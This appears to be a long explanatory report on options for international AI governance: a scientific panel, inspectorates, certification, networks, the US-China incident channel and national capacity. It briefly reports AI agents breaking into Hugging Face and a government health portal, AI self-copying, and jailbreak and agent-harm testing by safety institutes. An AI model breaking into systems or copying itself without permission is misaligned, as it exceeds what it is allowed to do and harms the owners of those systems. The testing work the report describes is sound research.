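A scientific body requires the least of states because it makes no rules. The UN's scientific panel on AI follows the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and released its first global assessment in Geneva in July 2026. Regulators who cannot test AI models themselves can use its findings. But *International AI Institutions* reports doubts about copying the IPCC, because researchers who study digital technologies often lack access to the data they need, and because the IPCC drew on almost two decades of earlier international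 assessments. Scientific findings also do not oblige developers to do anything, so the South-East Asian regulator would understand the chatbot fraud better but still have no power over the American company.

An inspectorate would send people into the laboratories and data centres. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) argues that the UN deals with the effects of AI but is absent from the places where companies build it. Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the assurance that Britain and the United States get from testing frontier models. To show how little influence those 191 countries have, he cites an American export-control order that took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone in 2026. Two weeks later, the US government released it to about a hundred American institutions.

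Accascina cites the IAEA, founded in 1957, as a precedent. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre made the same comparison when he launched the September call. TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation* reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, favoured such an agency in 2023 but pointed out that only member states could create it.

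The IAEA precedent is weakest on whom the inspectors would visit. Trager and colleagues point out that under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations of states that have no nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to concentrate on the United States and China, whose position in AI resembles that of the nuclear powers. The nuclear powers also shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else, whereas powerful states' interests in AI diverge more. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action.

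Recent papers have worked out some of the details. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that certain events trigger closer scrutiny and that a first violation lead to mandatory correction and extra monitoring. It cites a plan by Robinson (2025) for a UN-convened agency by 2028, starting with talks between the United States and China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such proposals depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as chips that record their own use and cryptographic proof that a developer followed the rules in training.

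On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists in 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal. They called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A weak state could consult the registry without carrying out its own inspections, especially if the registry were public, as the scientists eventually want.

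The most demanding design is the "Off Switch" proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. States would build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development, then halt it until researchers could justify continuing, which might take decades. The team believes that companies are on course to build systems far more capable than people, with no reliable way to control them, and that human extinction is a likely result. It argues that even governments that don't fear extinction should want the switch, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and other security threats.

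A halt would require more of weak states if dangerous systems needed less computing power. As long as training takes many thousands of advanced chips, governments can concentrate on the few countries that have them. If better algorithms reduced that number, many more countries would have to find and monitor the chips on their territory. A halt would also make weak states wait longer for the benefits of better AI, a drawback the team acknowledges. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries behind the frontier will demand a share of the benefits before they join any international regime.

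### Whether certification would shut out poor states

Certification could harm the countries it is supposed to help. Suppose a start-up in Senegal trains a small model, and a local factory uses it to design clothes for export. If Senegal has no certificate, IAIO members would refuse the clothes. The factory could switch to a model from a certified country, but the start-up would lose its customer. Senegal would then have to buy AI from abroad instead of developing its own. A ban on chip exports to Senegal would also leave its regulators and universities without the machines they need to learn how to test models.

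Trager and colleagues expect developing countries to be able to join at low cost, especially if the IAIO monitors companies for them. They also want the IAIO or a separate organisation to share safe AI technology. The licensing thresholds would help too, because a country with no large data centres or training runs would have almost nothing to license, and the IAIO could certify it after little more than a check of its laws. Members could also limit their import bans to AI above the thresholds, which would exempt the Senegalese start-up.

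These answers depend on the IAIO having enough money for inspectors. If it had too few inspectors, a country that had asked for monitoring could lose trade while it waited, even though its government had done everything required. Members could avoid this by suspending trade restrictions against any country on the waiting list. They would also have to pay for most of the monitoring, since a fee that covered its full cost would keep out the countries that needed it most.

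### Capture

Capture occurs when companies or governments gain control of the body meant to oversee them. Centralisation may make this easier because lobbyists have only one institution to win over. Cihon and colleagues point to undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. An AI body would be especially exposed because most of the people who can write its technical standards work for a few companies. Two of the 12 people who wrote the IAIO proposal worked at Microsoft, although the proposal does not necessarily reflect the company's views.

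Companies already have prominent access to the UN. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies briefed the Security Council on the existential risks of AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* objects that Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, apart from member states' representatives, and that nobody from civil society spoke.

Frontier states could also capture a central body, since they may refuse to join without permanent seats or extra votes, and its founders might have to agree. The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for the IAIO, with seats that change hands as other countries advance and a continuing voice for states behind the frontier. Even under such a rule, the United States and China could agree on standards that suited their own companies and make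 it hard for newcomers to qualify. Frontier states, in turn, fear that other members will use the body to obtain technical secrets, as some apparently did at the IAEA.

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, limits capture by dividing its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. An AI body could likewise divide votes equally among three groups: frontier states, other states and civil society. But a frontier state that could not block a rule would have less reason to join, so the founders may have to choose between limiting capture and recruiting the states that matter most.

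Dividing authority among many bodies doesn't remove the danger either. Cihon and colleagues note that powerful actors can send representatives to every forum, while smaller ones cannot. The poor country with three AI officials could at least follow everything a single body did. But if frontier states or companies came to control that body, the country would have no other forum in which to challenge them.

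## The case for many overlapping bodies

People who prefer many overlapping bodies doubt that anyone could write a suitable mandate for a single one. Brookings points out that large language models wrote code better than their developers had expected, and that a model can gain abilities after release when other people train it further. A treaty drafted in 2021 would probably not have mentioned chatbots, and one drafted in early 2023 might have left out agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

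Brookings therefore recommends a "network of networks" like the internet. No central body governs the internet, and data can take another route if one is blocked. In the same way, several organisations could try different methods at once, and governments could copy what worked. If one organisation stalled, the others would carry on. Small groups of like-minded states could also act first and let others join later.

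The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has worked in this way. In 2016 Japan proposed that the group study AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed this work into the AI principles of 2019, which 44 countries came to support and the G20 used for its own declaration. In 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced models by the end of the year. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group that supports the process, and the OECD had designed a way for companies to report how they follow the code.

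When one body blocks a proposal, its supporters can also take it to another. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. The United States blocked it in the G7 in 2019, so its supporters took it to the OECD. It became the Global Partnership on AI, which started with 15 members in 2020, grew to 29 and combined its work with the OECD's in 2024. However, the project changed along the way. Its working groups helped governments apply the OECD principles, and the UN's scientific panel did not publish a global assessment until 2026.

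Brookings admits that the internet is a mixed precedent, because its open design also let harmful information spread and engineers had to add security later. Companies that would face a strong central regulator have an interest in the argument for overlapping bodies. Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its findings.

### Slow to create and hard to change

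Cihon and colleagues use the history of trade talks to show how slowly large negotiations can move. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. If governments had opened talks of that length when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they would finish in mid-2030. The Uruguay Round also had a broader agenda, which included services and intellectual property, so an AI body with a narrow task might take less time to negotiate.

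Cihon and colleagues still expect AI talks to be slow. A few states have far more at stake in the technology than the rest, and companies know much more about it than governments do. Both have made it hard in the past to agree on central rules for new technologies. While the talks continue, leading developers and states can establish practices that others later have to accept.

The quick successes of the network approach were mostly voluntary agreements. The Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration bind nobody, so their speed does not show that small groups could agree on binding rules as quickly. The scientists who called for an international containment body in October 2026 argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. A few days earlier, according to the news agency Report, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal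 with rogue AI systems. A binding regional law like the AI Act fits the network approach, but it gives no rights to a regulator in Kenya or Paraguay.

A central body may be unable to adapt when circumstances change. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty in the 1990s reforming how it makes rules and who takes part. If a prominent AI institution failed in public, governments might lose confidence in better proposals that came later. If it survived but achieved little, it could still prevent a replacement. A system of many bodies would fail as badly only if all of them failed at once.

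That protection depends on the bodies doing overlapping work. If the only organisation that tests whether models help people make pathogens collapses, ten others that discuss ethics will not fill the gap. The founders of a central body can also make it less brittle. Cihon and colleagues suggest scheduled renegotiation, rules that expire unless members renew them, and a structure to which members can add new parts.

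### Many members or strict rules

Every international agreement has to balance breadth, the number of states that join, against depth, the strictness of what they promise. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change wanted the United States to join but expected the Senate to reject a demanding treaty, so they settled on a system of pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which the president could approve without the Senate. The other parties accepted these weaker rules to include the United States, which later withdrew.

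Suppose 12 states would accept compulsory testing of AI models before release, while 150 would accept only a duty to report serious incidents. A single treaty with uniform rules would have to exclude most states or drop the testing. Two agreements could keep both the testing and the wider membership. Cihon and colleagues report a similar proposal for military AI, with separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them.

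Powerful states might then sign only the treaties that require little of them. A central body could also offer different levels of commitment through optional protocols, so the problem is a stronger argument against uniform rules than against a single institution.

### Choosing the most favourable forum

Forum shopping means taking an issue to the body most likely to give the desired result, as developed states did with intellectual property. A government can also leave an organisation, create a new one, or work through several and set them against each other. The United States has led most of the successful cases. Companies can also favour some bodies over others. Cihon and colleagues observe that leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group but seemed to give UN meetings less priority.

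Forum shopping can delay or weaken regulation. A government under pressure from voters may take a problem to a forum with no power so that it appears active while avoiding any real duty. But forum shopping can also free an issue from a body in which a few states block progress. Frustrated campaigners against landmines helped move the issue out of the UN's conventional weapons talks, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same.

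A new forum helps most when the willing states can achieve something by themselves. For example, states can start sharing reports of AI-assisted fraud without the United States or China. A treaty to limit the training of frontier models, however, would have little effect until it included a state that develops them.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded by governments in November 2024, is one of these smaller bodies. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor India belongs. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's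 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network has published three joint tests.

| Date | Subject | Leaders | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on three sets of test questions | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None |
| February 2025 | Two models in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore and Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili |
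| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity | Singapore; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and checked material in Kiswahili, helped analyse the cybersecurity results |

In the first test, the US institute found that Meta's Llama 3.1 did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language part of the second test. The institutes translated English prompts into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the prompts on two models with public weights, and another model graded the answers. Each institute then had people review the grades for answers in the languages they knew.

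Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in Japanese and Mandarin, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The safeguards worked worst against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. In several languages, including Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Vij and colleagues treat these findings as indicative because they ran the tests only once in each language and had a small group of reviewers.

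The third test gave agents simulated tools, such as one for reading files, and checked whether they would carry out harmful tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that its main purpose was to improve test methods, not to rank models. The most useful result for small institutes was that automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. A regulator in Nairobi who relied on automated grades to save money on Kiswahili tests would therefore be using them in a language where they tended to do worst.

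### What Kenya gains

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to record what each member did in the three testing exercises. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three and ran models in each. Australia ran its own tests in the last two. Neither Kenya nor Canada has any recorded model runs, so a lack of national wealth cannot fully explain why some members ran none.

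Kenya's role grew between the second and third tests. It contributed 10 of the 79 fraud tasks in the third, including some on phishing and impersonation, which brought local risks into an international test. Its staff co-wrote the reports on both tests. They also gained practice in designing tests for agents, which probably few regulators in countries of Kenya's size have had.

But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and set the rules for grading them. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya received direct access to the models, computing power of its own or a right to repeat the test. They conclude that taking part in evaluations does not by itself give an institute authority over them, and they think more resources on the same terms would not change this. They recommend that every member lead at least one part of a test, run models itself and have access for several years.

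They acknowledge that their evidence has limits. The published reports may leave out some of what smaller members did, and Kenya and Canada may have chosen to specialise. Kenya may also be less dependent after the second test than after the third. The second test's material is public, the software Singapore used is open source, and anyone can download the two models, so Kenya could repeat that test without permission if it had enough computing power. The third test included a closed-weight model, so repeating it in full would require access from the developer.

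### The network in late 2026

The network is still active, but it has shifted from joint tests towards written guidance. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first common guide, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute also wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's about what evaluators should publish, and France's about what to test first when resources are limited. The members plan further guides, especially on agents.

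The United States remains a member, although it did not take part in the third joint test. In February 2026 its standards agency said that the US institute would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026). The government has since renamed that institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The other nine members completed the test, which supports the claim that a network can carry on when one participant steps back. It is weaker evidence that a network can carry on after losing a leader, because Singapore and the United Kingdom were there to run the work.

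### States that cannot follow every forum

A network of bodies suits governments with the resources to take part in all of them. The poor country's three AI officials would already spend half their time on six international bodies, and a dozen would take up all of it. Technicians are scarcer still, and a country without any may gain little from a seat on a technical committee. Cihon and colleagues warn that the cost of taking part in a fragmented system may also exclude many civil society organisations.

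Supporters of a network can reply that a state can use a forum's results without attending it. Tanzania does not belong to the network of institutes, but its regulators can read what Kenya's institute found about harmful answers in Kiswahili. The new guide is meant to help evaluators who serve governments and businesses both inside and outside the network. Technical standards can spread the same way. The main international committee on AI standards had members from 59 countries in early 2025, and other countries can adopt its standards once it publishes them.

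*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the NAAIMES network, supports this reply only in part. It explains how to choose existing automated tests, run them and find errors in them. It also recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a sample of answers, which would help a regulator avoid the problem with Kiswahili. But it does not cover building new tests, interpreting results or probing a model's safeguards with hostile prompts. An evaluator who wanted to know whether a chatbot helps fraudsters in Khmer would probably need all three.

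Shared standards also reflect the views of those who write them. The guide draws heavily on NIST's draft guidance, and an absent state could not have argued for different priorities. This matters less for measuring errors than for deciding which harms developers must prevent. Brookings accepts part of the objection and wants low- and middle-income countries to have better access to standards bodies. Until they do, a state with three officials could use the published work of most forums and send people only to those whose rules it will have to follow. It would still need someone with enough technical knowledge to identify those forums.

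## The case for acting through the few states that host frontier AI

People who favour acting through the frontier states argue that a poor country with three AI officials would have less to do if developers had to fix dangerous faults before releasing their models. Companies in the United States and China train most frontier models, so a rule in either country can protect users in countries that have no AI regulator. If American law required developers to test their chatbots for fraud in South-East Asian languages, pensioners in the region would be safer even if their own governments did nothing.

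Agreement should also be easier among a few states than among the UN's 193 members. Suppose a rule takes effect only if every party accepts it, and each government has a 98% chance of accepting, whatever the others do. Two governments would both accept about 96% of the time, but all 193 would do so only about 2% of the time. The real gap is smaller, because governments influence one another and many treaties take effect before every state has joined. Small clubs such as the G7 can often act faster, as *International AI Institutions* notes, but the United States and China lack the shared views that make this possible.

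### Leicht's case against advance agreements

Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that national interests, domestic politics and timing make it nearly impossible to agree on meaningful international rules before advanced AI arrives. He expects governments to make narrow agreements, mostly after something has gone wrong.

The United States has little reason to negotiate because it can regulate its own AI companies without other countries' help, though it may want factories, military bases or support for export controls from them. China could propose a treaty, but countries that depend on American chips and models would hesitate to join for fear of losing access to them. Effective checks on compliance would also expose American and Chinese secrets, such as model weights and training methods.

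Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's evidence is their response to a plan from the end of the Biden administration, which sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to the best American chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers. Leicht thinks governments aware of the stakes would have bargained hard over their places, and that the affected governments barely tried. This evidence is now dated, since 22 signatories backed the call for control of frontier models in September 2026.

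Even governments that agreed today might disagree by the time a treaty was ready. The EU AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. Once AI became politically prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers and reopened the compromises the advisers had reached, and the act almost failed. Leicht expects a global treaty to go through several such upheavals.

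Leicht's precedents are agreements that became possible when interests changed. The naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran addressed one danger from one country, and China and Russia both supported it. Leicht admits that the Iran agreement did not last and that leaders negotiating in a crisis can make terrible mistakes, as they did at Versailles. He therefore wants experts to draft short proposals in advance, so that leaders at an emergency summit could adopt parts of them.

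Events in 2026 fit his prediction fairly well. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two months later the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The EU AI Act is a partial counterexample because it passed despite difficult negotiations and now binds foreign developers, but the EU didn't need American or Chinese consent to pass it.

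### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

An extraterritorial rule affects conduct outside the territory of those who made it. The AI Act has this effect on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks:

1. A company that puts such a model on the EU market comes under the act wherever it is based. If it is based outside the EU, it must normally appoint a representative there.
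2. The company must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Some open-source models have lighter duties.
3. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.
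4. The European Commission can demand information, test the model, and order the company to change or withdraw it. It can also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

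The EU AI Act protects people elsewhere only if companies make the same changes for all their users, a pattern scholars call the Brussels Effect. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, including $2 billion in the EU. A $50 million safety test costs far less than a fine of up to $300 million, and once the developer has fixed the faults the test finds, it has little reason to keep selling the faulty version in Africa. But if following a rule worldwide cost it $3 billion a year in sales, it would do better to make a separate European version or leave the EU. A country where the developer earned only $5 million could pass the same law and have almost no influence on the developer.

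Some of the EU AI Act's benefits stay in Europe. A developer must report a serious incident to the EU authorities, but the act gives a regulator in Nairobi no right to see the report. American pressure may also weaken the rules. Leicht thinks the US government has had some success in obstructing the act.

### Chips and Pax Silica

Only a few countries can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. A government that controls one of these inputs can influence AI projects abroad by requiring export licences, deciding which buyers qualify and on what conditions, and checking that the goods do not end up elsewhere. US rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

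AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip US controls let China buy under licence. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own chips, and he thought it was probably many years behind.

Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced a rule to stop this. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures, and it could withhold materials of its own. It had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and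 antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to end later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

These controls do little for global safety by themselves. They may slow the development of dangerous models in China, but they do not make a model trained in California safer. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would eventually end this American influence. Donald Trump acknowledged the problem on 20 November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A government could instead require safety testing for every chip licence, but it would then have to check how buyers used the chips.

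The United States also works with other suppliers through Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration it launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom. India joined in February 2026 and the EU in June 2026. The members aim to secure supplies of everything from minerals to chips and data centres, and to depend less on countries that might cut them off. The group issued its San Francisco Declaration in November 2026.

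Pax Silica's members could enforce joint conditions on chip buyers, but its founders set it up to protect supply chains, not to test AI models. Membership does not guarantee access to chips either. The November rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, which is a member.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

A direct agreement between the United States and China would cover the two states that matter most. Even a simple warning system needs several parts, as technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the warnings. An agreement to limit AI development would also need a way to check that both sides were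 keeping to it.

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

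Later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026".

It is unclear whether officials held that exchange as a separate meeting. It was still due on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November, but press accounts of the summit do not describe a session of the dialogue.

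Trump and Xi discussed AI. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. None of these statements places a duty on a developer. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to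 the most the relationship allows.

### What rivals could share

The overlap between safety and capability research makes rivals wary of working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or give a rival a chance to cause harm.

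Some kinds of safety work carry these dangers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can make the model more useful as well as safer. Testing whether a model helps people build biological or nuclear weapons may reveal sensitive knowledge about those weapons. If two states build shared testing software, one could hide a backdoor in it.

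Bucknall and colleagues find that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be better topics for cooperation between rivals. Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims about an AI system, for example that a developer stayed below an agreed limit on training compute. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps for reporting an incident. Rivals could develop both without giving each other their models. But the paper assesses the risks of working together and does not measure how much safety each topic would add.

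The Cold War offers precedents for both joint research and one-sided sharing. American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification methods, which helped later arms control agreements. In the early 1960s the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could similarly share a technique for stopping AI systems from copying themselves without permission, if the technique revealed nothing sensitive.

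### Countries without a say

An agreement between two frontier states would leave other countries exposed to risks they had no part in accepting. Australia reported in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The planned channel would let the United States warn China about such an incident, but it does not require either country to warn Australia. The two powers would also choose which incidents were serious enough to report. They would probably include an attack that shut down a hospital or threatened nuclear command systems, but they might leave out fraud carried out in Khmer.

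Supporters can reply that these countries would still get safer models. The two governments could also publish their warnings, or let other countries join the channel once it worked. But until they did, those countries would depend on the two governments' goodwill.

Frontier states can also withdraw access to their technology, as the United States did when an export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline. On 16 November, the Trump administration exempted American companies from its new chip licences for five countries. Four days later, Trump said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad. A government in Malaysia or Brazil counting on American data centres would have had trouble planning around both announcements.

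A frontier state that cuts off its customers risks losing them to Chinese suppliers or to models with public weights, which gives it some reason for restraint. The threat of a cutoff is more serious for a country that has built its hospitals or tax system around one foreign model and cannot quickly replace it.

The scheme also fails if a frontier state is unwilling to regulate. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration relies on a voluntary accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Users abroad could benefit from these controls, but their governments could do nothing if a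 company missed a deadline.

Supporters of the frontier-state approach can answer that a UN agency could not compel an unwilling United States either. Political will can also change quickly after serious harm. Trump had long argued that regulation would help China win the AI race, yet he announced the joint guardrails as technology outages grew in the United States. This supports Leicht's view that governments act in response to events, but rules adopted after a disaster come too late for the people it harmed.

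### Could middle powers bargain together?

Middle powers are states with some international influence but far less power than the United States or China. Some people want them to pool their bargaining strength. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case for this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, arguing that middle powers negotiate from weakness if each deals with a great power alone.

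As with certification, the threat to close markets grows with each country that joins. A developer might give up 3% of its revenue to avoid one country's testing rule, but it would be less willing to give up 30% to avoid the rule in ten such countries. Some middle powers also control essential inputs, such as Taiwan's chips and the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for chip factories.

Leicht doubts that a middle-power coalition would work. He argues that these governments know less about AI than the frontier states and have little influence over them, and that Washington or Beijing might see a joint proposal as an attempt to catch up. The United States could also split the coalition by offering individual members easier access to chips. Many likely members already belong to Pax Silica, which ties them more closely to Washington.

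The Netherlands shows that a middle power can resist some of this pressure. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that export controls were his country's own decision. He opposed an American bill that would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. But he was defending the Netherlands' own power to decide, and few other countries have a chip-equipment maker like ASML.

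A coalition would have a better chance if its members began by asking developers only for the incident reports they must already give the EU. Sending another copy would take a company little extra work, so it would have less reason to leave their markets or ask the US government to intervene. Each government would still need people who could understand the reports and act on them, and Leicht himself wants much more work on AI expertise in middle powers.

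## The case for building national capacity first

This shortage of experts is why some people want to build national capacity first. Bąk and colleagues, who write from Asia, argue that capacity-building is the foundation of AI governance and that governments should stop treating it as a secondary matter of development aid. A legal duty is of little use to a defrauded pensioner if no regulator can investigate the chatbot, no auditor can check the developer's claims and no judge can decide who owes compensation. Bąk and colleagues also want training for members of parliament, procurement officials, incident responders and civil society groups. These people would also need tools, such as tests in local languages and systems for recording harm.

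GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, most of them non-binding. A ministry that could not apply earlier declarations will probably be unable to apply a new one.

Bąk and colleagues also see capacity as a matter of sovereignty. A government without its own experts cannot negotiate confidently with a frontier developer, and foreign consultants or companies may end up writing its laws. Suppose a developer offers a health ministry a cheap chatbot for rural clinics, and the ministry has only the developer's test results, all in English. If an official and a nurse had first tested the chatbot on 50 common questions in the local language, the ministry could ask for changes before signing.

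Rules may also fit a country badly if it had no part in writing them. According to the technology news site Data Phoenix, the Council of Europe drafted its AI convention with its 46 member states, five observer states, the EU and six other countries. None of these states was African, though five were Latin American. The convention is a binding treaty, and the EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. An African government that joined now would accept a text it had no chance to amend.

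Bąk and colleagues think debates led by companies and security agencies overlook some harms, including exploitative work, abuse of women and the exclusion of languages and cultures. They want international lists of AI risks to include harms that affected communities have identified. Giving every government a seat would not guarantee this, since a labour ministry may know little about how an app treats migrant workers.

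### What governments asked for in 2026

Governments also appear to want national capacity built first. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the South African news site IT-Online.

This is good evidence that the governments that replied want help, but weaker evidence that poor states do, because the reported result does not separate governments by region or income, or include the number that replied. Even if each of the 193 UN members had sent one, governments would have supplied only about one in eight submissions. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not be typical of their groups.

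A government that ranked capacity first may still care about safety. It may have put safety a close second, or it may want capacity because it would make AI safer, which is why Bąk and colleagues want it. Governments also have more to gain from capacity-building than most other respondents, since much of the money would go to them. They may also have understood capacity differently, with one government thinking of a data centre and another of inspectors.

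### Access, building and governing

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, recognised this ambiguity in their summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they called for "capacity, not access alone" and distinguished between countries' ability to develop, govern and benefit from AI, so "capacity" can mean any of the three.

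| Meaning | Example | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | A clinic uses a chatbot that a foreign company built | More people benefit, and more people can suffer harm |
| Ability to build AI | A university has the chips, data and engineers to train a model in Amharic | The country depends less on foreign systems but may create new risks |
| Ability to govern AI | A regulator finds a dangerous fault and suspends the service | Harm falls, if the government is willing to act |

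Legal capacity for AI is the ability to govern it. A country can have some of this ability without being able to build frontier AI. Kenya's institute, for example, checked Kiswahili answers from models that Kenya had not built. A country can also host a large data centre run by a foreign company and still have no engineers who can train a model or officials who can test one.

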